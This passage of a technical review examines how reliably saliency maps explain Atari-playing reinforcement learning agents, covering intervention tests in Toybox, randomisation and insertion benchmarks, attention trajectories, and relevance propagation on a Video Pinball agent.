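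This is much stronger evidence than the readings of the ordinary agents because the researchers knew which cue gave away the answer, so a map that stayed dark at the hint pixels would have counted against the method. The controls rule out the possibility that the method simply highlights any small bright mark, since it would then have highlighted the hint pixels at the top of their frames as well.

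Greydanus and colleagues judged the difference by eye and did not measure its size. In some Breakout frames, the agents with useful hints were also sensitive to the ball. Scrambling the hints during play would have shown how much these agents depended on them, but the published results include only maps and scores from games with unscrambled hints.

Finding an unknown flaw is also much harder than finding a planted one. The hints were visible in every frame, in a place where nothing else happens, and the researchers knew where to look. A natural shortcut may involve the ball or a paddle, where viewers expect a highlight and would not find one suspicious. The researchers also had control agents for comparison, whereas someone auditing a single downloaded policy usually has no version known to be free of the flaw. Greydanus and colleagues called the example "contrived" in their workshop paper.

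Research on image classifiers supports this caution. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on planted cues such as a hospital tag on an X-ray. Saliency maps could reveal a visible cue if the researchers already knew what it was and examined images that contained it. When the cue was unknown, none of the methods detected it conclusively, even when the researchers compared the faulty network with a sound one. Some maps highlighted a cue that the network was not using. In a study with 200 participants, people who did not know what to look for could not detect the problem with any of the explanations.

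That result comes from gradient-based maps of classifiers, so it applies to blurred game frames only by analogy. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes its generality, arguing that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues.

### Diagnosing weak agents

Greydanus and colleagues made their last set of maps for Ms Pacman, Frostbite and Enduro, where their A3C agents never reached human-level scores. They already knew from the scores that something was wrong, and they used the maps to look for the cause.

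In Ms Pacman, the player clears dots from a maze while avoiding ghosts. Several partially trained agents seemed to use the cleared corridors to track the player's position. The maps did not highlight the player's icon or the ghosts, which the researchers took as the reason the agents kept getting caught. This led them to check the rewards, and they found that the agent received zero, not a penalty, when a ghost caught it. They suggested that this gave the agent too little information to learn that ghosts are dangerous.

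Anyone can check the zero reward in the game, and the map helped by prompting the researchers to look. It is less certain that the zero reward explains the failure. An agent that gets caught loses a life and the points it could have earned with it, so the training signal does contain some information about ghosts. That signal is weak because, with the team's discount factor of 0.99, a point 300 decisions away counts for only about 5% of its value. The researchers could have tested the explanation by adding a penalty for getting caught and training again, but they did not report doing this.

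They gave even shorter diagnoses for the other two games. Frostbite requires the player to jump between floating platforms, and the map highlighted the goal at the top of the screen instead of the next platform. In Enduro, a racing game, it highlighted the distant mountains instead of a nearby car. The researchers guessed that the agent was using the mountains to steer, but they did not remove the mountains to see whether its steering changed. They also had no strong Enduro agent for comparison, and such an agent might use the mountains too.

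Outside researchers can rerun only some of this work. The code repository, *visualize atari* (Greydanus, 2017), offers trained networks for the strong-agent and hint-pixel experiments, and the xaitk-saliency developers host their own copy of the strong Breakout agent. The repository lists no weights for Ms Pacman, Frostbite or Enduro. Testing those three diagnoses would require training new agents, which might fail for different reasons than the original agents did.

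## Breakout and Amidar: testing saliency claims by changing the game

Researchers often leave their readings of saliency maps untested, as Greydanus and colleagues did. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence for claims about agents, with 46 such claims in total. In all 46, the researchers took a highlighted region to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour. They backed only three of the 46 claims with further experimental evidence.

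Those three claims held up. Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their visualisations that a Ms Pacman agent had memorised positions, so they drew an extra pellet beside a path it had followed in training. The agent ignored the pellet and repeated its old moves. In Space Invaders, they turned the aliens' triangular formation upside down, and an agent that habitually shot from the left edge kept doing so and failed to clear the aliens. The third claim was that a Seaquest agent seemed not to know when to surface, and the researchers who made it then watched the agent suffocate in further games. Researchers may be less inclined to publish a map together with a test that refuted their reading of it, so these three successes may not be representative.

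Atrey and colleagues had two main complaints about the other claims. The first was that they were subjective, because a saliency method contains no definition of "aiming" or any other human concept, so each viewer supplies one. Their list includes the claim that a racing agent in Enduro "celebrates in advance", made after its highlight moved from the cars to the counter when 13 cars remained to be passed. Another viewer could conclude from the same frames only that the counter helps to predict reward.

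Atrey and colleagues' other complaint was that no observation could show some of the claims to be false. Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, wrote that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy and shot at it. Atrey and colleagues could not see how anyone would test for misunderstanding. But their complaint applies more to the wording than to the idea. If the agent treats divers as enemies, replacing a diver with an enemy of the same size should leave its moves unchanged, and anyone able to edit the game could check that.

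### Why the test has to change the game state

Breakout's program draws each frame from the game state, which includes the positions of the ball, the paddle and the remaining bricks. Blurring a frame after it is drawn gives the network an image that no game state could produce, such as a court with a smeared ball, and training did not prepare it for such images. Atrey and colleagues therefore argued that claims about balls or tunnels should be tested by moving the ball or tunnel in the game state and letting the game draw the result.

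They distinguished three kinds of intervention:

| Intervention | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Pixels only | Adding noise too faint for a person to notice |
| Semantics-preserving | Pixels and game state, but not the concept under study | Mirroring the Breakout court, so that a tunnel is still a tunnel |
| Fat-hand | Pixels, game state and, unintentionally, the concept itself | Teleporting the player to a new position |

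Most saliency methods use distortions. Object saliency, which Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, is a partial exception. Their software finds each object by sliding a small template picture across the screen. It then paints over the object in the background colour and runs the network again. The object's score for action $a$ is

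$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

where $s$ is the original screen and $s_o$ the screen without the object. If painting over a ghost raises the Q-value of moving right from 4.0 to 5.5, the ghost scores −1.5, and Iyer and colleagues would call it a "bad" object. Unlike a blur score, $w$ has a sign. Some of the edited screens are also ones the game could draw, because an enemy can really be absent. A screen without the player usually is not.

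To make a claim testable, Atrey and colleagues recommended writing it in a fixed form:

$$X \text{ is salient} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the agent has learned } R, \text{ which results in } B$$

Here $X$ is a set of concepts visible to a person on the screen, $R$ is what the network has supposedly learned to represent, and $B$ is a behaviour. For Breakout, $X$ is the bricks, $R$ is the ability to recognise a partly finished tunnel, and $B$ is moving the paddle to send the ball towards the tunnel. Because the network's weights are fixed after training, the highlight should follow the tunnel wherever the experimenter puts it if $R$ is the right explanation.

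### Toybox

The usual Atari emulator gives researchers no convenient way to move a tunnel in Breakout's wall of bricks. Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018), in *ToyBox*, rewrote Breakout and other Atari games from scratch so that a researcher can pause a game, export its state as readable data, edit the data and resume play. By 2019 the suite had three games, Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019), in *Toybox*, measured its version of Breakout running at 230,000 frames per second, compared with 52,000 in the emulator.

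The copies are close but not exact, because the original source code is unavailable. Tosch and colleagues trained 30 agents per game in each system and found similar scores and rankings in Breakout and Amidar. They could not properly compare Space Invaders scores because their version has only the first level. Since they trained separate agents for each system, their comparison does not show that a policy downloaded from one of the public collections would play normally in Toybox.

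Atrey, Clary and Jensen avoided that problem by training their own agents in Toybox, using A2C for 40 million steps. Their code repository, *saliency maps*, has commands for training such agents but no published releases, so anyone repeating the experiments probably has to train a new agent. For every experiment, the team made three kinds of map, based on gradients, blurring and objects.

### Moving the tunnel

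In the Breakout experiment, the saliency map highlighted a tunnel through the wall. Atrey and colleagues shifted the whole wall sideways, moving the tunnel with it. The highlight weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, so they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, and they mirrored the court. The highlight still did not reliably follow the tunnel. They concluded that its brightness depended heavily on location, and that a tunnel forming just before the highlight appeared did not prove that the tunnel caused it.

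This is good evidence against the general claim that the agent recognises tunnels wherever they appear and that the map lights up for this reason. Atrey and colleagues concluded only that the aiming hypothesis does not hold for "all possible tunnels". Greydanus and colleagues had made a narrower claim, about one agent whose map lit up at the far left of the wall, and Zahavy and colleagues found a DQN agent that also dug its tunnel on the left. An agent may have learned to dig in just one place, and its map could then light up only there.

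The experiment also did not measure where the ball went, which is the behaviour the claim was about. Even an agent that aims at every tunnel could have a lopsided saliency map, because its network has separate outputs for left and right and training does not force them to mirror each other. Removing the tunnel might change the outputs a lot on one side of the screen and only a little on the other, even if the agent makes the correct move on both.

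Foley and colleagues had already run a behavioural test on two other agents. They trained both in Toybox using PPO2, one for 10 million steps and one for 50 million. For each brick in the wall, they removed the rest of its column, so that one hit would complete a tunnel. The agent had one life and the equivalent of four minutes of play, and they repeated each set-up 30 times. The median time to remove the column's last brick ranged from 17 to 400 steps. Whatever the board looked like, the agent with less training tended to send the ball to the right side, while the other tended to send it to the centre column.

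Both agents were strong players, with average scores of 407 and 777 in a game where clearing one wall is worth 432 points. They appear to have dug tunnels because they kept hitting the ball to the same spot, which doesn't require recognising a tunnel. The researchers found this limitation by changing the game, without using saliency maps. They found another limitation when they varied the ball's launch angle. The longer-trained agent sometimes kept bouncing the ball straight up and down off the centre of the paddle and made no progress.

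If "aiming at a tunnel" means responding to the state of the wall, the results for these two agents count against the narrow claim too. They don't show whether the claim holds for the agent that Greydanus and colleagues released, which would have to be tested directly. That agent has an LSTM, which carries information over from earlier frames. Atrey and colleagues warn that their method would not work well for repeated interventions on such agents, though a single change in each game might still be informative.

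### Changing the displayed score

Amidar is a game like Pac-Man in which the player covers a network of corridors while avoiding enemies. The maps highlighted the player's icon, as expected, but often highlighted the displayed score just as strongly. Atrey and colleagues suggested that the agent might be using the score to guide its route. This could work because the game is deterministic, so an agent that always takes the same path reaches each score at the same point.

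They altered the score in four ways and recorded the first 1,000 steps of play, averaging over 50 samples. They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 at the same intervals, froze it at a number from 0 to 200, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. The agent collected different amounts of reward in each condition, usually because it died early. Yet the score's brightness on the object saliency map changed over time in nearly the same way as in an ordinary game.

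Atrey and colleagues then correlated the change in reward with the change in saliency, both measured against the ordinary game. For object saliency, the correlations were 0.274 for the resets, 0.142 for random scores, 0.119 for the countdown and 0.041 for the frozen score. They described all but one as insignificant, but their p-values are below 0.001 for all except the frozen score. The relationships are still weak, since even the largest correlation accounts for less than 8% of the variation. Part of the correlation may come from how they handled early deaths. When an agent died early, they kept its reward at the last value and set its saliency to zero, which moves both measures away from the ordinary game at the same time.

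The experiment therefore shows that the map is a poor guide to how well the agent will play. But the map correctly identified a dependence on the score, since changing the score made the agent play worse even though it has no effect on the rules of Amidar. The map could not show how the agent used the score. A saliency value measures only the size of the network's reaction, and erasing "40" might push the agent left as strongly as erasing "90" pushes it right. Some of the drop in performance may have come from unfamiliar numbers, particularly in the countdown from 3,000, so the route-guide hypothesis is plausible but unproven.

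### Measuring the distance to enemies

While watching the Amidar videos, Atrey and colleagues had the impression that enemies lit up when they came close to the player. The natural explanation is that the agent has learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. They measured each enemy's distance and saliency over 1,000 frames, then moved salient enemies closer and farther away and measured again. If nearness makes an enemy brighter, the correlations should be clearly negative:

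| Enemy | Object map, ordinary play | Object map, enemy moved | Blur map, ordinary play | Blur map, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

The value of −0.298 is probably a misprint for −0.030, because its p-value is 0.35 and a correlation that large over 1,000 frames would be highly significant. If so, only enemy 4 shows the expected pattern on the object maps during ordinary play, and enemy 3 shows the reverse. When the researchers moved the enemies, no correlation on the object maps was significant.

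Atrey and colleagues also reported no correlation for the blur maps, but that claim is too strong. In ordinary play, all five enemies were somewhat brighter when close, and the p-values make chance an unlikely explanation. When the researchers moved the enemies, the pattern mostly disappeared, and only enemy 1 still showed a weak correlation. So the viewers' impression had some basis in the blur maps, but distance was probably not the main cause. The evidence is weaker for the other four enemies because they were salient less often, which left fewer cases to analyze.

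Tosch and colleagues tested the behaviour itself on an A2C agent they had trained. Enemies in Amidar follow fixed loops and do not react to the player, so an agent can survive by memorising where they will be. When the researchers gave the enemies new ways of moving, including chasing the player on sight, and started them close to the player, the agent at first did surprisingly well because it was using up its jumps, which let it pass over enemies. Without the jump button, it died quickly under every movement rule except the one it had trained on. The researchers concluded that agents may have memorised the enemies' paths rather than learned to avoid enemies. Changing the game exposed this weakness, as it had exposed the Breakout agents' weakness.

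### Maps with a behavioural check

Later researchers have largely accepted the criticism but kept using the maps. In his survey, Saulières refers readers to Atrey and colleagues for a detailed analysis, but he also calls saliency maps fashionable and lists 32 works under that heading. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a review, adds the objection that a map covers only the current state and leaves out the agent's plan, its goal and outside events. Better interventions on a single frame would not fix this. *Interpretability in Action* (2024), a study of the Minecraft agent VPT, acknowledges that gradient maps have "many issues" but uses them as one more check on hypotheses from other experiments.

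Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried hardest to answer the criticism. They trained ten Breakout agents with each of four algorithms and added up the saliency on each object over 50 fixed frames, so they could compare agents by numbers rather than impressions. Late in training, the bricks received about 60% of the total in agents trained with DQN and its variant QR-DQN, but only about 20% in A2C and PPO agents. Skill alone does not explain the gap, because QR-DQN reached about 400 points, like A2C and PPO, while DQN levelled off at about 200.

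They then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which altered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of them. The maps pointed to a weakness that ordinary scores had not revealed, and a separate test confirmed it in many agents. The finding is more modest than a claim about tunnels, because it shows that some agents depend on the bricks' familiar appearance but not what they use the bricks for.

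Beylier and colleagues also built a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward. The agents' maps still gave it some weight, and in 100 trials the agents sometimes went after it. Swapping the two balls' colours did not change the agents' preferences.

### Whether the next agent would do the same

An explanation may be correct for one agent and wrong for another trained with the same algorithm but a different random seed. In *Measuring Interventional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, Avery, Kenney and colleagues (2022) asked how often this is likely to happen. They call a training procedure interventionally robust if the agents it produces choose similar actions after someone changes the game. Jensen, who worked on Toybox and the saliency experiments, also worked on this study.

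They tested eight algorithms in the three Toybox games. For each combination, they trained eleven agents, took 30 game states from one agent's play and compared the actions of the other ten. They repeated this after each of 88 changes to Space Invaders, 70 to Amidar and 39 to Breakout, such as removing an enemy, adding a piece of corridor or widening the paddle. Their measure for a state is

$$R = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{JSD}}{\log_2 N}$$

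where $N$ is the number of agents and JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures in bits how much their choices differ. If ten agents all move left, JSD is 0 and $R$ is 1. If five move left and five move right, JSD is 1 bit and $R$ is 1 − 1/3.32, or about 0.70. Values that look respectable can therefore mean considerable disagreement. Breakout has only four actions, so ten agents that each pick one action cannot score below about 0.41 however much they differ.

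After 10 million frames, six of the eight algorithms had agreement scores between 0.50 and 0.67 on the altered Breakout games. Agents that play well do not necessarily agree. In Space Invaders, DQN was among the better players but had an agreement score of only 0.36, while VQN, one of the weakest, had 0.94. Agents can also agree because they have learned almost nothing. Early in training, DQN agents had agreement scores of nearly 1 in all three games because they kept choosing the same default action.

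Agents trained with A2C, the algorithm used in the saliency experiments, scored 0.41 on the altered Amidar games, which is about as much disagreement as an even split among four moves. This probably overstates how much the agents differ, because A2C samples its actions at random and the published procedure compares those samples, so even ten identical copies would not always agree. Avery and colleagues also acknowledge that agents could follow the same broad strategy through different individual moves, although they think this unlikely. Still, a new A2C agent trained to repeat the Amidar experiments may not depend on the displayed score in the same way as the original.

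## Whether saliency maps track the trained network: measured comparisons

When a claim based on a saliency map fails after someone changes the game, the map may have misrepresented the network, or the viewer may have misread an accurate map. *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022; first released in 2021) raises this problem with the experiments of Atrey and colleagues. It scores the maps by computer, without a human viewer, using two measurements developed for image classifiers. One replaces the network's weights with random numbers, and the other reveals pixels in order of their importance on the map.

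### Randomising the weights

A saliency map should depend on what the network has learned. If a trained agent's map looks the same after its weights are replaced with random numbers, the map cannot be showing anything the network learned.

A team led by Julius Adebayo turned this idea into a test in 2018. The tester randomises the network's layers cumulatively, from the output layer back to the first, and draws a new map after each step. A similarity score compares each new map with the original. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that drops negative values as it works back through the network, did badly. Adebayo's team compared it to an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without any training.

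A method that passes may still mark the wrong pixels. In the two-pixel policy from the first section, the gradient map would change if the weights changed, but the pixel it highlighted had no influence on the agent's choice.

The verdict can also depend on the similarity score. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of an image classifier, one map looks like a clear failure by cosine similarity, which was 0.963 between the original map and the one after full randomisation, but the top 10% of patches in the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out another common score, structural similarity, because patterns in the input image can keep it high even when the weights are random.

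### Revealing pixels in order

An insertion test starts from a covered frame and uncovers the pixels that the map ranks highest, a few at a time. The tester runs the network after each step and plots its output. If the map correctly identifies the pixels that matter to the network, the output climbs early and the area under the curve is large. A deletion test starts from the full frame and covers the highest-ranked pixels first, which should make the output fall quickly if the map is correct. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common version for agents, in which researchers remove the pixels or game states that an explanation marks as critical and measure how much worse the agent performs.

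Suppose a frame contains a score display, a ball and a paddle. Let $s$, $b$ and $p$ be 1 when the corresponding region is visible and 0 when it is covered, and let the network compute

$$Q_{up} = 0.6s + 0.3b + 0.1p \qquad Q_{down} = 0.6s + 0.1b + 0.1p$$

Map A ranks the score display first, then the ball and the paddle. Map B puts the ball ahead of the score display. The tester can track the Q-value of "up" or its advantage, which is the amount by which that Q-value exceeds the average over all actions. With so few steps, the average output can stand in for the area under the curve:

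| Map and output | One region visible | Two regions | All three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A, Q-value | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| Map B, Q-value | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Map A, advantage | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Map B, advantage | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Map A scores better when measured on the Q-value, and map B scores better when measured on the advantage. The results differ because the score display contributes most to the predicted reward, but only the ball affects the choice between up and down.

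Insertion tests, like perturbation maps, rely on screens that no game would show, so the result can depend on whether the tester covers the frame with black, grey or noise. The tests also check only how a saliency map ranks the pixels, so they cannot show whether an agent is aiming at a tunnel or merely reacting to some bricks. The supplier of a network may also be able to make its saliency maps misleading.

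### Five methods on four games

Huber and colleagues trained a separate DQN agent for each of four games, Ms Pacman, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. They published their code but did not announce releasing the agents' weights. DQN plays Breakout and Space Invaders very well and the other two games badly, so the benchmark covers both strong and weak agents.

They compared five perturbation methods. The blur method of Greydanus and colleagues and SARFA, which concentrates on the chosen action, were already familiar from Atari research. Occlusion sensitivity paints over a small square and records how far the chosen action's Q-value falls. RISE covers the frame with many random masks and scores each pixel by the Q-values the network produced while that pixel was visible. LIME divides the frame into patches of similar-looking pixels, deletes random combinations of them, and fits a simple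 model that predicts the network's output from the remaining patches.

In the randomisation test, which used 1,000 frames per game, most maps changed considerably. The main exception was the blur method, whose maps changed little when only the output layer was randomised. This is a serious fault, because the output layer has the most direct effect on the decision.

Huber and colleagues then looked for the cause. Using black circles instead of blurred ones made almost no difference, but scoring only the chosen action, instead of summing the changes over all actions, made the maps depend much more on the output layer. This supports Puri and colleagues' earlier objection to the blur method's formula. It also makes sense mathematically, because if a blur strongly changes the 512 activations below the output layer, a random output layer will probably turn that into a large total change in the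 Q-values, much as a trained one would. The test did not include the A3C agents that Greydanus and colleagues released, which output logits instead of Q-values.

LIME also did poorly on one of the three similarity scores, which compares the directions of edges. Its maps of a given frame always use the same patches, so the borders between patches don't change with the weights. It did well on the other two scores.

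The insertion test gave a much messier picture. At each step the software uncovered 84 pixels, about 1.2% of the frame. Huber and colleagues used two kinds of cover, black and random brightness, and tracked both the advantage and the Q-value, which they divided by its value on the full frame. For Ms Pacman, the average areas under the curves were:

| Method | Q-value, black cover | Advantage, black cover | Q-value, random cover | Advantage, random cover |
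|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Blur | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| SARFA, black | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| LIME, SLIC patches | 2.47 | 0.67 | 0.62 | −0.36 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

With a black cover, occlusion was best for the Q-value and SARFA for the advantage. The same two methods were also best in Frostbite. In Breakout, versions of LIME were best for both, though the scores varied enormously from frame to frame.

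With a random cover, RISE did best on the Q-value in three of the four games. On the advantage, a random map beat every method in Frostbite and Space Invaders. The blur method beat the random map in all eight comparisons with a black cover, but only three of eight with a random cover.

Changing a single setting could reverse the result. When Huber and colleagues switched the occlusion method from black to grey squares, its Ms Pacman score for the Q-value rose from 0.54 to 2.98 with the random cover but fell from 3.08 to 0.32, worse than a random map, with the black cover. Methods did well mainly when they hid pixels in a way that resembled the test's cover.

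The highest scores also call for some caution, because a method can raise its score by finding pixels that make the network overestimate the value of a screen that would never appear in the game. Each Q-value curve ends at 1, so if the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, as the scores of the random maps suggest, an area of 3.08 means that the network's Q-values for partly covered frames were on average about three times its Q-value for the real frame. Huber and colleagues found that their agents sometimes gave even a fully covered frame a higher value than the original.

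The ranking also partly reflects computing time. Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations of settings and, for each method, kept the one with the best insertion score among those that took at most about three seconds per map. Blacking out single pixels scored 6.76 on their combined scale but took 11 seconds, so they used two-by-two squares, which scored 2.33. Tuning by score was reasonable, because people who adjust a map until it looks sensible may end up with one that is convincing but doesn't reflect the network.

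Huber and colleagues concluded that none of the methods can identify in general which region mattered most to a decision, and that researchers should choose a method to suit their specific question. In Ms Pacman, none of the SARFA maps they examined highlighted the displayed score, while maps from the other methods often did. The score helps to predict reward, but a player does not need it to choose a move, so a highlighted score may reflect the network's estimate of the state more than its choice of action. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) similarly separates explanations of an agent's behaviour, its outcomes and its predictions.

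### Gradient maps of a submarine that keeps its depth

The benchmark left out gradient methods. In *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) compared six of them on Breakout and Seaquest, but judged the maps by eye. They trained several kinds of agent themselves and did not announce a release of the weights. They preferred guided backpropagation, the method that had failed the randomisation test on image classifiers, and argued that the edge-detector criticism does not apply to reinforcement learning.

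Rosynski and colleagues' main example is a Seaquest agent that stays at one depth and shoots left or right when something appears there. Its saliency map highlighted a fish at that depth much more strongly than two fish elsewhere. The researchers inferred that the agent had memorised its behaviour and would hardly react if fish began to swim diagonally, but they did not test this by changing the game. Anyone watching the agent can see that it stays at one depth, so the map adds only that the agent seems to ignore the other fish. A more flexible agent might also ignore them, at least until they came within range.

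The unequal highlighting of the three fish counts against the simplest version of the criticism, that saliency maps only detect edges, because an edge detector would outline all three alike. However, an untrained network can also be more sensitive to some parts of the screen than others. Rosynski and colleagues could have settled the matter by randomising their agents' weights, but they reported no such test.

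A better case for the maps comes from debugging. One of their networks, which had separate streams for the value of the state and the advantage of each action, scored over 3,000 points in Seaquest, so nothing seemed wrong. Guided backpropagation showed strong but chaotic gradients in the value stream, and the team then found two programming errors there, a wrongly connected layer and a mistake in merging the streams.

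Other evidence from Rosynski and colleagues points the opposite way. One of their new methods, G1Grad-CAM, produced clear Seaquest maps after only 325 episodes of training, when 75% of the agent's actions had been random. They recommended it as an early sign of learning, since learning was not visible in the rewards until about 1,500 episodes. But the method highlighted nothing for the same type of agent after 5,300 episodes. A map that is clearest for a barely trained network may be showing the objects on the screen rather than what the network has learned about them. A map of the untrained network would have been a useful comparison.

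They also found no visible relation between the maps and the chosen action, even with methods designed to explain one action at a time. They suggested that averaging inside the method hides the differences. The benchmark suggests that the maps may also look alike because the Q-values of all actions include the same estimate of the state.

### Curves of reliance during training

Beylier and colleagues obtained the Breakout percentages described earlier by turning their maps into curves that show how much an agent relies on each object as training proceeds. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit for an output back through the layers. For an object $o$, they computed

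$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \sum_{k \in S} R_k(x)\, R_o^{(k)}(x)$$

Here $X$ is the set of 50 frames, and $S$ contains the units in the last hidden layer that together account for at least 90% of the credit. $R_k(x)$ is the credit that unit $k$ receives from the output, and $R_o^{(k)}(x)$ is the part it passes on to the object's pixels. If one unit receives 0.6 of the credit and passes half of it to the ball, and another receives 0.4 and passes on a tenth, the ball gets 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34.

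Because the frames are fixed, any change in a curve must come from the weights. Such a change rules out a pure edge detector, whose curves would be flat, but does not prove that the map is faithful.

In Breakout, all four algorithms soon shifted credit from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle, before the agents' scores improved much. DQN and QR-DQN, the two that failed when the bricks changed colour, later shifted credit back to the bricks. Beylier and colleagues traced part of this bias to the replay buffer, which stores past experience that these two algorithms reuse in training. When they retrained the agents with buffers of between 100 and a million steps, larger buffers raised the bricks' share of the credit from about 25% to about 60%. Among DQN agents that played about equally well, those with smaller buffers coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was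 weaker for QR-DQN, and each setting had only three agents.

A custom version of Pong tested the link between credit and behaviour more directly. When hitting the second ball earned points, the credit shifted to that ball and the agents moved toward it. In trials where an agent could reach only one of the two balls, it usually went for the one with more credit. The agents that chased a worthless second ball fit this pattern, and their scores alone would not reveal this unintended strategy.

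A third experiment is less convincing. Beylier and colleagues trained a simulated arm to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a screen. The agents relied more on the sensed position of the arm than on vision, perhaps because the buttons never moved. Attribution to the buttons was higher for agents trained with moving buttons, which the researchers took as a sign that the first group had overfitted. But the second group barely learned the task, averaging −4.5 against the first group's 76.4, so the groups also differed in skill. A better test would have been to move the buttons for the agents trained on fixed ones.

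Beylier and colleagues repeated the game experiments with three other kinds of map, made with plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of a frame) and the blur method. All four kinds indicated that DQN and QR-DQN relied heavily on the bricks, and all four showed the same preferred ball in Pong, but the amounts differed. In the custom Pong games, the three alternatives assigned more than 60% of the importance to the background, and SmoothGrad made the bricks look more important to A2C and PPO agents than the other methods did. For the arm, plain gradients showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically conclusive.

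Object size also distorts saliency shares. Doubling the size of the ball in Pong gave it a much larger share before training, when the network's weights were random. A figure such as 60% for the bricks is therefore hard to interpret by itself. The difference between two agents on the same frames is more informative.

### Newer tests and a known mechanism

Some recent studies score maps on how well they pick out the pixels that matter for the task, which is easy to confuse with faithfulness. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an F1 score of 0.566 on this measure for agents trained with its own method, against 0.463 for the next best method. That is encouraging if the maps are faithful, but the score doesn't measure faithfulness, because a faithful map of an agent that relied on the background would get a low score.

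*GRAF-VLA* (2026) applies a removal test to robot policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Its maps had the largest advantage when the test altered only a few patches of the image, and no advantage when nearly all were altered. In another comparison, a rival method was slightly better when few patches were altered, but GRAF-VLA matched or beat it when more were. As in the Atari benchmark, which method does best depends on the details of the test.

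All these measurements are indirect because nobody knows the true reasons for a trained network's decisions. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) rebuilt the Atari console so that gradients can pass through it. Its memory and screen match those of a reference emulator on all 64 games they tested. Every step from the joystick to the picture is known, so a gradient map that attributes a pixel to a particular byte of memory can be checked against the program. So far they have demonstrated this only on the path from joystick to screen. They have not scored competing methods or included a trained agent, so a method that explains the console correctly could still fail on the network that plays it.

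## The Video Pinball agent that nudges the table

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to examine agents for Video Pinball and Breakout, six years before Beylier and colleagues built their curves on the same technique. Lapuschkin's group wanted to know whether networks with high scores solve their tasks in a sensible way. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do sums but was watching the reactions of the person asking. The pinball agent collected its points without using the flippers.

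The team trained its own game-playing networks using a public implementation of DQN. It pointed readers to the training code, the LRP software and the weights of an image classifier from the same study, but listed no weights for the Atari agents.

### Sharing an output among the pixels

LRP starts from the output to be explained, here the Q-value of the action the agent chose, and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides the amount it receives among its inputs. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the shares that reach the pixels, $R_p$, sum to the output:

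$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

For all but the lowest layer of the Atari networks, the share that unit $j$ passes to its input $i$ is

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{(x_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_k (x_k w_{kj})^+}\, R_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation of the input, $w_{ij}$ is the weight on the connection, and the plus sign means that a negative product counts as zero. An input's total is the sum of the shares it gets from all the units it connects to.

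If an output unit has two inputs with activations 2 and 1 and weights 0.3 and 0.2, the products are 0.6 and 0.2, so the output is 0.8. LRP gives 0.6 to the first input and 0.2 to the second. If the second weight is −0.2 instead, the output falls to 0.4. LRP then gives all 0.4 to the first input and nothing to the second, even though the second input lowered the output from 0.6. This version of the rule gives no credit to inputs that lower the output, while other versions keep their negative shares.

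The lowest layer needs a different rule, because a black pixel has a value of zero and would otherwise never receive any relevance. For that layer, Lapuschkin and colleagues divided the relevance in proportion to the squared weights, $w_{ij}^2$, regardless of the pixels' values.

### From the pinball maps to the replay

According to Atari, the player in Video Pinball works the flippers with the joystick and can nudge the table by holding down the button while pushing the stick. Too much nudging causes a tilt, after which the ball scores no more points and the player loses any extra balls.

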